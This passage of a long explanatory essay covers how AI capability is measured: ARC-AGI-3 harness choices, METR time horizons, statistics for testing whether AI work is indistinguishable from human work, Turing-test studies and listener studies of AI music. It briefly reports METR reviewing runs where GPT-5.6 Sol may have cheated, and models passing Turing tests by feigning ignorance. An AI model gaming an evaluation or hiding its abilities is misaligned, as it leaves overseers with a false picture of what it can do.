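| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

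Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that these settings match the ones in its own products.

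OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is sound if the claim is about what customers can get from the product. ARC Prize wants the Standard harness to put every company's model behind the same minimal interface, which makes it the better choice for comparing models. ARC Prize also believes that a future, fully general AI should be able to solve the games through that interface.

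Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely Astra's 99.9% appeared next to Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Generalizing from the items

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check, but most jobs are not like that. METR warns that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. METR also times people who start with little background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelance contractor, so someone who already knows the project may finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

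Growth in time horizons seems to generalize across fields better than the horizons themselves. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but quite different horizons. We therefore can't assume that a horizon measured on software tasks applies to another kind of work.

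Multiplying an AI's time horizon by a given amount does not always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people thirty minutes were barely harder for the AIs than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily after that. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

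METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

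Another way to test the generalization is to give the AI real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its general index of AI capabilities. The result depends on one organisation's standard, but it is evidence that a model can lead on benchmarks without being ready for a particular job.

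Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim from data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. By his reading, AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he projects from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Those multiples are rough, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself and estimated the benchmark horizons from a capability index instead of measuring them. Experts in a particular field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would explain some of the gap but not all of it. Hong's results point in the same direction as Naam's.

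### How much judgment remains

Objective scoring takes human judgment out of grading each output, which is especially valuable when the grader works for the company that built the model. But people still use judgment to design the test and interpret its results. Mathematicians chose FrontierMath's problems, METR decided how to treat cheating, and ARC Prize decided what a model may remember between moves. People also have to decide whether 50% or 80% is good enough, because the data don't determine that.

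Grading can also involve some human judgment. METR uses software and manual checks to flag runs that may involve cheating, then several people review them and decide whether to change the runs' scores. In Sol's case, those decisions mattered more than the automatic grading.

Defenders of objective scoring can reply that these choices are written down, so other people can find and correct mistakes. People can check an answer key line by line, whereas a listener who dislikes a song may not know why. The organisers can also apply a new rule to old attempts without running the test again, as METR did for Sol.

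Good evidence supports this reply. Epoch found the errors in its own benchmark and announced them before it had finished correcting them. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and it lists the fix in a public log. METR also publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outside researchers can test its assumptions. After OpenAI's complaint and the Astra results, ARC Prize committed to reporting both harnesses, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explain the difference. TNW acknowledged that its coverage had left out the condition that made the comparison misleading.

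Correcting errors can take a long time, though, and depends on who has access to the test. Epoch completed the main FrontierMath collection in February 2025, more than fifteen months before it released the corrected version. FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, and most of METR's tasks are private. This makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking them. Companies may also be involved in evaluations of their own models. OpenAI supports FrontierMath, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

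## What "indistinguishable" means and how a panel tests it

An AI's work is *indistinguishable* from human work if a test shows that the detection rate lies within a stated margin of chance, for a stated panel, comparator and amount of material. People often use the word more loosely, whenever a panel fails to tell the two apart, but the panel may have failed because the test was too small or too crude to reveal a difference. Results can also vary with the panel and the amount of text. Readers who see one page of a ghost story may do no better than guess, while an editor who reads ten whole stories may pick out the machine's every time.

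Computer science has a stricter version of the same idea. According to a blog post from MIT's Poggio Lab, when a program uses artificial randomness, as in encryption, its output must be indistinguishable from what real randomness would give. Cryptographers require this to hold against every test that a computer could run in a reasonable time, whereas a panel applies only the tests its members think of.

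### Setting up the test

Suppose a publisher wants to know whether an AI can write ghost stories that a magazine's readers can't tell from the ones it prints. The organisers might draw 100 of the magazine's ghost stories at random from the last five years and turn the subject of each into a short brief for the AI. If the AI writes one story per brief, the result measures its ordinary output, but if an editor picks the best of twenty, it also measures the editor's choices. The organisers also have to sample the judges from the magazine's readers, because a result from psychology students may not apply to them.

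Matching removes differences that have nothing to do with the claim. If the AI's stories are all 900 words long and the magazine's run to 3,000, a judge can tell them apart by length alone. The organisers can pair each human story with an AI story of similar length on the same subject, much as one trial of AI songs used matched pairs. But they shouldn't match on the quality under test. If they kept only the human stories that sounded most like the AI's, the test would be easier to pass and the stories would no longer represent the magazine.

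To blind the judges, organisers should hide more than the authors' names, because fonts, file names and stray remarks such as "Here is your story" can also reveal the source, as can the speed of the replies in a live conversation. They should also shuffle the items and make sure that the people who deal with the judges don't know which items came from the AI. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that participants who had played more games were better at detecting AI, so the verdicts a judge gives after practice may not measure the same skill as the earlier ones.

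Organisers can check that judges are paying attention by adding *catch trials*, items that an attentive judge should get right. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues used them in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a large study from the neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman's group. On average, judges identified the machine's responses in more than 75% of these trials, which suggests that they weren't answering at random.

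### Pairs, single items and ratings

The judges also need a specific task. They can read one story and say whether a human wrote it, read two and pick out the AI's, or rate each story's quality without guessing its author. Ratings test for *parity*, which means that judges rate the AI's work as good as the human's, even if they can easily tell which is which.

Judging items one at a time is a problem because people differ in how readily they call something human. In their 2023 study, Jones and Bergen found that participants judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7% of games and real humans to be human in 66%. Their verdicts therefore separated the two groups to some extent, even though 49.7% on its own looks like pure chance.

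*Signal detection theory*, a branch of psychology and statistics, separates a judge's sensitivity from this kind of bias. Imagine that every item gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is. The impressions vary from item to item with a standard deviation of 1, and the machine's items seem more machine-like on average by an amount called *d*′ ("d-prime"). If the judge sees one item of each kind and picks the more machine-like, the chance of being right is

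*P* = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The √2 appears because the judge compares two impressions, and the difference between them varies more than either does alone. When *d*′ is 0, the detection rate is 50%. When it is 0.36, the rate is 60%, and when it is 1, the rate is 76%.

For single items, *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of machine items that judges call machine, *F* is the share of human items they call machine, and *z* is the inverse of Φ. In the 2023 study, *H* is 50.3% and *F* is 34%, so *d*′ is about 0.42. Judges with that sensitivity would have a detection rate of about 62% if they saw a human and GPT-4 side by side.

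The same conversion casts doubt on the title of Jones and Bergen's 2024 paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and recognized actual humans as human 67% of the time, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 59% in pairs. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes bell curves with equal spread and treats a varied panel as a single judge.

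### Why a failure to find a difference is not enough

Suppose 50 readers each compare one pair of stories, and 30 of them pick out the AI's. The detection rate is 60%, but if all 50 were guessing, the result would be at least that far from an even split about one time in five. It is therefore not significantly different from chance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so the data are compatible with guessing and also with readers who are right nearly three times out of four.

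To reach significance with 50 judgments, at least 33 must be correct (or at most 17, if the readers are systematically wrong). If the true detection rate is 60%, the chance of getting 33 or more is only about 24%. The chance that a test will reveal a difference of a given size is its *power*, and this test would miss a real difference three times out of four. Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80%. The number of judgments they would need here is

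*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 0.1 is the gap between 60% and 50%.

Even with 194 judgments, an ordinary significance test doesn't show that the work is indistinguishable, because it assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that. The smaller the panel, the harder that evidence is to find, so a careless organiser with a tiny panel is the most likely to "pass" the AI. An *equivalence test* instead assumes that the true rate lies outside a margin the organisers name in advance, such as 45% to 55%, and looks for evidence that it lies inside.

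The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data rule out a rate of 45% or less, and the other whether they rule out 55% or more, each at the 5% level. The AI passes only if both answers are yes, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to fit inside the margin. If the true rate is exactly 50%, a power of 80% requires

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

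The figure 1.282 replaces 0.84 because the result can now fail on either side, so each of the two tests can have only a 10% chance of failing. With 860 judgments, the observed rate must be between about 47.8% and 52.2% to pass.

Organisers have to decide how large a margin is acceptable, and it helps to convert the margin into a share of judges. If 10% of judges always know which story is the machine's and the rest guess, the detection rate is 10% + 90%/2 = 55%. A panel can therefore stay within a five-point margin even if nearly one judge in ten always identifies the machine's story.

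| Margin around 50% | Independent judgments needed | Share of judges who always know, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About 215 | 20% |
| 5 points | About 860 | 10% |
| 2 points | About 5,350 | 4% |

These numbers also apply only if the true rate is exactly 50%. If it is 52%, which is well within the five-point margin, the organisers need about 1,700 judgments.

These figures assume independent judgments, as if a different person judged each pair, but most organisers ask each judge for several. Some judges are sharper than others, so ten judgments from one person carry less information than one from each of ten people. A common correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments from the same person. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so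 the required number rises from 860 to about 1,630. At a correlation of 1, ten judgments from one person would carry no more information than one. The same problem arises if hundreds of people judge the same five stories, since one clumsy story could determine much of the result.

### How much material the judges see

A long text gives a judge more chances to notice something odd than a short one. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how quickly such evidence adds up. In his *sequential test*, the judge considers one observation at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* applies this test to Turing's game, where the judge chooses between two hypotheses, "is human" and "is machine".

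An ideal judge knows exactly how likely the human and the machine each are to write any given *token*, a word or part of a word. The judge starts at even odds. After each token, the judge divides the probability that the human would write it by the probability that the machine would, and adds the natural logarithm of the result to a running total. To keep the error rate at 5%, the judge stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, at a total of ln 19 ≈ 2.94 or −2.94.

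The average evidence per token is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two sources, measured in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A divergence of 0.01 nats means that a typical token shifts the odds by about 1%. The judge ends on the right side 95% of the time and the wrong side 5% of the time, so the final total averages 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or 0.9 × 2.94. Dividing that by the evidence per token gives the average length of text needed:

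(0.9 × ln 19) / 0.01 ≈ 265 tokens

That is about 200 words of English. If the machine improved until the divergence was 0.005 nats, the judge would need twice as much text.

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used this calculation to build a forecasting method that Epoch AI calls the "direct approach". They define a model's *k-performance* as the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably tell the model's work from a human expert's. In one of their examples, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster. Most games end well before 250 moves, so the grandmaster would struggle to identify the program in a single game.

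The method then uses *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how a language model's error falls as developers train larger models on more data. Part of the error never goes away, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The method treats the rest as the divergence between the model and human writers. From this, Barnett and Besiroglu estimate the computing power needed to train a model that could pass as human over the length of, say, a scientific paper. They regard the result as an upper bound, since developers might find an easier way to build an equally useful system.

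Real judges are much slower than Wald's. The method accounts for this with a "slowdown factor", so in the example above, a judge who is ten times slower needs about 2,650 tokens, and one who is fifty times slower needs about 13,250. Epoch's staff were very unsure of the factor and put most of their probability between about 10 and 290. In the online discussion *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a critic objected that the part of the error that never goes away depends on the type of model and need not equal the unpredictability of human text. The respondent conceded this but suggested that it matters less for models that can represent a wide enough range of patterns.

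A more basic objection is that evidence may not arrive steadily. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, points out that nearly all of a model's outputs might look human while a few contain an obvious sign that a machine made them, like the badly drawn hands in some AI pictures. He also suspects that human judges sometimes read evidence as pointing in the wrong direction, which a slowdown factor doesn't capture.

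A test of single items can easily miss rare signs of AI authorship. Suppose that one AI story in 50 contains a blunder that no human would make, and the others are perfect imitations. Judges who each see one pair would identify the AI story 51% of the time, which is well within a five-point margin of chance. Someone who read 100 of the AI's stories would have an 87% chance of finding at least one blunder.

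Sameness can also give away a large set of AI outputs, even when each one is plausible. Suppose that 10% of an AI's stories have a heroine called Elena, compared with 1% of human stories. The name isn't odd in any one story, and even a judge who knew both percentages would be right only 54.5% of the time on single stories. But the judge would expect about ten Elenas in 100 AI stories and one in 100 human stories. Organisers need to compare whole collections to detect this kind of difference. Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023), in *A Statistical Turing test for generative models*, propose a framework for measuring how much the range of machine-produced content differs from the human range in a given context. The difference may not matter to a publisher who wants one story, but it would soon matter to readers of a magazine that fills every issue with the AI's work.

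### When the machine seems more human than the humans

The best-known panel result for a recent system is Jones and Bergen's 2025 test of GPT-4.5, in which participants took the model for the human in 73% of rounds. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the peer-reviewed version, with a longer follow-up. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online research platform. Each spent four rounds as the interrogator and four as the hidden human. Interrogators exchanged messages with both the hidden human and the AI for up to five minutes and received no feedback between rounds.

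Each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with its persona at most once, so repeated verdicts from the same interrogator are not much of a problem for that figure. The persona was a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose it after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the human.

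| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 84 of 151 (56%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 16 of 95 (17%) |

GPT-4.5 clearly passed by Turing's standard, but interrogators detected it 27% of the time, which is too far from 50% for it to count as indistinguishable from a person. Anyone who reversed their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. The signal-detection measure *d*′ is about −0.87, which means GPT-4.5 seemed distinctly more human than the people did.

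Jones and Bergen reply to this objection that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed, interrogators might consistently pick the one with the livelier manner. This is true of particular pairs, but if both contestants were drawn at random from the same pool, each would win half the time on average. GPT-4.5 with its persona won 73% of the time, so it differed from the typical participant. Part of the gap may exist because only the model was told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. The researchers suggest that people with the same instructions might have done as well as the model.

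LLaMa-3.1's overall rate of 56% looks closer to indistinguishability, but it combines a rate of 45% among the undergraduates with 65% among the Prolific workers. If we treat the rounds as independent, the 90% confidence interval is about 51% to 61% for the combined rate and about 37% to 53% for the undergraduates alone. Neither fits inside a margin of 45% to 55%. The researchers' main test was only whether interrogators did significantly better than chance, and they acknowledge that this involves confirming a null result.

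They included ELIZA, an old chat program, partly to deal with this problem. Interrogators spotted it far more often than chance, so the test could detect some differences. But ELIZA is easy to spot, and a panel that identifies it about three times out of four might still miss a difference that would produce a detection rate of 55% or 60%.

The 15-minute test tripled the time limit and nearly tripled the number of messages. LLaMa-3.1 still did well, although its rate among Prolific workers was nine points lower than in the five-minute test. Wald's reasoning would predict a drop, but this one is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so we can't tell how the extra time would have affected GPT-4.5's 73% rate.

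### Imitation compared with performance

Zhang and colleagues went well beyond conversation, collecting 36,499 responses from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks. They then ran 72,191 Turing-like tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. The judges saw one response at a time and decided whether it came from a human or a machine. Because many verdicts came from the same people, they carry less information than 72,191 independent ones would.

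The researchers summarize each task with a detectability score, the average of the share of human work and the share of AI work that judges identify correctly. A judge who called everything human would score 50%, so the score can be interpreted only alongside those two shares.

| Task | Human responses judged human | AI responses judged AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 67% | 46% | 57% |
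| Associating one word with another | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Listing objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements over an image | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The averages are all fairly close to 50%, but they combine models that imitate people well with models that imitate them badly. For example, judges identified 60% of the captions by a model called ClipCap as AI-written, but only 37% of those by another model, BLIP.

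The judges in the conversation task read finished transcripts. When Zhang and colleagues let judges question a person and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 directly, the judges identified the model every time. They could now ask about personal matters or technical subjects, and the model's refusals to answer sometimes gave it away. Response times and lengths may also have helped. The judges did make mistakes with a different model, whose safeguards the researchers had disabled, but they detected it more often in longer conversations. A transcript test and an interview can give very different results, so the choice between them should depend on whether people will only read the AI's work, as with a short story, or can also question the AI, as with a support assistant.

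How well a system imitated people bore little relation to how well it scored on standard measures. The researchers compared the two directly for image captions, using scores such as BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with human captions of the same image. A model called GIT scored higher than BLIP on captioning, but BLIP passed as human more often. Some large general-purpose models were no better at imitation than older ones built only for captions. This evidence comes from one task and a modest number of models, and overlap with human wording is an imperfect measure of a good caption. In the object task, the most human-like system, Detectron, also did very well on standard measures. Still, we have good reason not to infer one kind of score from the other.

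### From indistinguishability to competence

Barnett and Besiroglu state the assumption behind many panel tests in three words, "indistinguishability implies competence". Sempere gives an example. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced a collection of code, that should be enough to show that the AI can program. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The humans in the comparison do the task competently.
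2. On a fair sample of the task, the judges can't tell the AI's work from the humans'.
3. If the AI's work were worse in any way that matters, the judges would notice and could use the difference to tell the two apart.
4. So the AI's work is not worse in any way that matters.
5. A system whose work on a fair sample is as good as competent human work can do the task.
6. So the AI can do the task.

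The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 depends on whom the AI is compared with. If judges can't tell its poems from a bad poet's, that shows only that it can write bad poetry. Establishing premise 2 requires an equivalence test and a fair sample of outputs, including the rare blunders. Premise 5 is close to the definition of a capability, as long as the sample represents the task and nobody corrected the outputs.

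Premise 3 is the weakest. Suppose patients compare a leaflet by a pharmacist with one by an AI. Both are clear and friendly, but the AI has written 500 milligrams where the right dose is 50. The patients may be unable to tell which is which, and the error could kill someone. Premise 3 is far more plausible for a panel of pharmacists, who would probably notice the error. But they would notice because they know the right dose, so they might as well check it directly. For determinate tasks, an objective score often gives better evidence of correctness than a panel's failure to spot the machine.

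Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence that people miss real differences in the text. They trained a simple classifier on numerical representations of the captions, and it correctly identified 72% of the human captions and 83% of the AI ones without seeing the images. Human judges, who saw the images, correctly identified 67% and 46%. The classifier had far more training, however, and the human judges outperformed it when the researchers gave it only as many labelled examples as people received in a feedback experiment. Among the chatbots, Blenderbot was the easiest for the classifier to detect and the hardest for human judges.

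In some catch trials for the eye-movement task, the researchers laid a set of eye movements over a different image, so the gaze was unrelated to the picture. Judges got only 50% of these right. They weren't simply careless, because they were 82% accurate when the gaze stayed fixed on one random spot. A machine could therefore pass such a panel's test without looking at the right part of the image.

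Judges can also fail to look for the differences that matter. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. GPT-4.5's 73% is good evidence that it could pass as a stranger in casual chat, but weak evidence about its reasoning. *AI and its consequences for the written word* observes that people infer intelligence from a chatbot's fluent wording, which isn't logically valid even when the conclusion is true.

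Premise 3 is much stronger for some tasks of judgment. If a bar owner wants background music that customers enjoy, a difference that no customer could notice hardly matters. But the judges have to hear as much of the music as the customers will, because a difference that nobody notices in one song might annoy everyone by the end of the evening.

An AI that judges can tell apart from humans may still be able to do the task, as Turing conceded. Barnett and Besiroglu mention that a model can be very good at Go while playing quite unlike a human. Judges may even identify an AI because it does better than the humans. Suppose a translator makes one slip per page and an AI makes none. A judge who works this out can identify the AI from the first clean page.

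A system can therefore pass more easily by hiding what it can do. Jones and Bergen found that some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a contestant to be human because the contestant didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by displaying their knowledge. The same GPT-4.5 model's rate fell to 36% without the persona. GPT-4o without a persona scored 21%, about the same as ELIZA's 23%, though it can do many more things than ELIZA.

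## Music: can listeners tell, and compared with what?

Whether a song is good is a matter of judgment, so people who claim that AI can make music rely on listeners for evidence. But they often treat three different claims as one: that listeners can't tell a machine made the song, that they like it as much as a human's, and that it can succeed in the market. A dull song may pass as human because many human songs are dull, and a listener may love a track while knowing that it came from software. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (Kader and Karmaker, 2025) distinguishes tests in which listeners judge who composed a sample from tests in which they judge which sample is better.

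### Echoes of Humanity

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test of whether listeners can tell AI songs from human ones. They collected the AI songs from a Reddit forum where people post what they have made with Suno, which turns a text prompt into a finished song. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of music by independent artists on the site Jamendo, made four years before Suno's release.

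Each listener heard four test pairs, each with one AI song and one human song. For two of the pairs, a computer paired songs at random from a pool of five AI songs and five human ones, so a metal track might be paired with a pop song. The other two came from a set of ten closely matched pairs. The researchers built this set using software that measures how similar two recordings sound. They chose the most similar pairs that shared a genre and met their rules on length and language.

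A fifth pair tested attention with the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song identified as non-human in its first line. Of the 504 people who reached this pair, 337 knew the Beethoven and answered correctly. The researchers also dropped anyone who already knew a song in the test pairs, which left 308 listeners and 1,232 answers. The attention test removes careless people but also some who don't know classical music, so the panel may have been more musical than the public.

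When songs were paired at random, listeners who named one of the two as the AI's were right 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. They did significantly better than chance when the paired songs were similar, getting 66% right.

These rates leave out nearly half of the answers. Listeners could answer that the first song was AI, the second was, both were, neither was, or that they couldn't say. They named just one song as AI in 57% of their answers, chose "both" in 20% and "neither" in 16%, and couldn't decide in 7%. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, so only an answer naming one song could be correct. Of all answers, 34% were correct.

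Whether 34% is better than chance depends on the kind of guessing we compare it with. Picking one of the five options at random would be right 20% of the time, and always tossing a coin between the two songs would be right 50% of the time. A more realistic guesser would name a single song as often as these listeners did, 57% of the time, and toss a coin to choose which one. That guesser would be right about 29% of the time (0.57 × 0.50). By that standard, the listeners had a slight ability to detect AI.

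Listeners called the AI song AI in about 54% of cases and the human song AI in about 43%, counting an answer of "both" as calling each song AI. Those who chose to name one song correctly picked the AI song 60% of the time. If everyone had been required to name one, and those who had declined to do so had guessed at random, the overall detection rate would have been about 56%.

The 53% for random pairs doesn't show that listeners couldn't tell the songs apart. If listeners named a single song equally often for both kinds of pair, the 53% is based on about 350 answers, and its 90% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 57%, which extends beyond a margin of 45% to 55%.

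### Why matching helps listeners

Listeners did better when the songs were more alike because fewer irrelevant differences distracted them. A listener who compares a metal track with a pop song hears dozens of differences, and almost none of them have anything to do with AI. If both songs are slow electronic pieces with similar singers, a slightly robotic voice is easier to notice. Matching usually makes a test harder by removing clues such as length, but genre was no clue in the random pairs because the pool had one AI song and one human song in each genre.

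Signal detection theory leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that two songs in a pair make similar impressions on a listener because they share a style, and call the correlation between those impressions *r*. The detection rate is then

*P* = Φ(*d*′ / √(2(1 − *r*)))

When *r* is 0, this is the ordinary formula for a choice between two items. As *r* rises, the variation that the songs share cancels out, so the same sensitivity *d*′ produces a higher detection rate. But matching would have to be extremely effective, with *r* at about 0.97, to explain the whole gap between 53% and 66%. Even if the true rate for random pairs were 57%, *r* would need to be about 0.82.

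Some of the gap may come from the songs themselves, because the researchers randomized which pairs each listener heard but chose the songs for the two sets separately. The AI songs in the similar set may have been easier to spot. The main statistical model, which allows some pairs to be harder than others, gave the effect of similarity a p-value of 0.0999, above the usual 0.05 cutoff. Simpler models gave much stronger results, but they treated answers about the same pair as independent. Pairing each AI song with both a similar song and an unmatched one would separate the effect of similarity from the effect of song choice.

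Experience made a difference too. In the main model, the odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for over ten years as for people with less than a year's practice. Familiarity with AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4.

The comparison was with independent artists, not hit records, and people probably post the Suno songs they are proudest of. Some posts also carried a label for lyrics that a human had written, so the listeners weren't always judging the AI's work alone. The result dates quickly as well. By the time the study came out, Suno had released a more advanced model, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?*

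### The 97% figure

A much more famous number comes from the streaming service Deezer (2025), which commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries. Respondents listened to three tracks and said whether each was fully AI-generated, and 97% "failed". Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) reported that 97% of listeners cannot distinguish AI songs from human ones. In 2026, BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* still reported that only 3% could.

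Anyone who didn't get all three tracks right counted as failing, according to O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*. Someone with two right answers went into the same group as someone with none. A person who tosses a coin for each track has a 1 in 8 chance of getting all three right, so pure guessing fails 87.5% of the time. Even good listeners would often fail:

| Chance of judging one track correctly | Chance of failing the three-track test |
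|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 87.5% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 90% | 27% |

Only about 270 of the 9,000 respondents labelled all three tracks correctly, while random guessing would have produced about 1,125 perfect scores. Two of the three tracks were AI, and many people may assume that a song is human unless something seems wrong. Someone who ignored the sound and called each track AI one time in five would get all three right 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% of the time, close to the observed 3%. Respondents could instead have heard a difference and attached the labels the wrong way round, as happened with GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. Separate results for each track would help to distinguish a habit of answering "human" from a reaction to the music, but Deezer's announcement gives only the combined figure.

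O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. One person got all three right, and 43% of the group's 30 judgments were correct. Several people said that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and called it human. Thirty judgments prove very little, but these explanations show how people can notice a difference and still give the wrong answer.

Three tracks are also a tiny sample of music. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) describes them as rock, two made by AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Surveying 9,000 people gives a precise result for those three tracks, but only weak evidence about jazz, or even about rock with modern production.

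Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, Deezer's second survey, reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet about 57% of the people who joined Deezer from other services that October had at least one such track. The two figures describe different people, and the second depends on the accuracy of Deezer's detection software, but it seems likely that many people don't notice AI music when nobody has asked them to look for it.

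### Liking the music and knowing who made it

A preference study by Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) used human songs from the same Jamendo collection. According to Figueiredo and colleagues, the researchers used each song's descriptive tags, such as its genre, to create a closely related AI song. Participants generally preferred the AI songs, which is evidence that listeners like AI music at least as much as music by independent artists. Together with the 66% detection rate on similar pairs, this suggests that people can often recognise AI music and still like it, though the two studies used different AI songs and different listeners.

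It is less clear what the participants liked. In *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) warn that inexperienced listeners may confuse the artistic quality of a piece with the audio quality of the recording. A commercial AI service may produce a cleaner sound than a musician recording at home, so a listener could prefer the AI's track for its production even if they think the musician's song is better.

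Preferences may also depend on what people believe about the composer. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) had 178 people each rate 18 short instrumental tracks from a set of 76 made with AI. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. They told a third group that the tracks were a mixture of human and AI work, and had them guess which were which. The soundtrack group gave the tracks an average rating of 3.18 out of 5, compared with 2.88 from the AI group and 2.87 from the guessing group.

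The researchers concluded that people's general attitudes to AI mattered more than the label. After they adjusted for attitudes, personality and other differences between participants, the label's effect was no longer statistically significant. But the estimated effect fell only from 0.30 points to 0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.43), so it may well be real. Participants also reported their attitudes after rating the music, so the label may have influenced their answers. The word "soundtrack" also suggests drama and strong emotion as well as a human composer. The choice of AI tool had a clearer effect, with Suno's tracks scoring 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

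Earlier studies differ on whether listeners rate music lower when it is labeled as AI-made. Stammer and colleagues review some that found no such penalty for string quartets or contemporary pop. Shank and colleagues found one for classical music but not for electronic music, and Ansani and colleagues found that people rated identical piano performances higher when they thought the performer was human. This penalty matters for predicting sales, since the public often finds out who made a song, but it isn't evidence that the AI composes badly, because the notes are the same under either label.

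### Charts and streams

Several AI acts found an audience in late 2025. Breaking Rust, an act whose vocals, instruments and image are all AI-generated, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart with "Walk My Walk", DW reported. According to Superinteressante's *Você consegue distinguir uma música real de uma criada por IA?*, three tracks by the AI soul singer Sienna Rose entered the Viral 50 playlist on Spotify, where the act had more than 2.6 million listeners.

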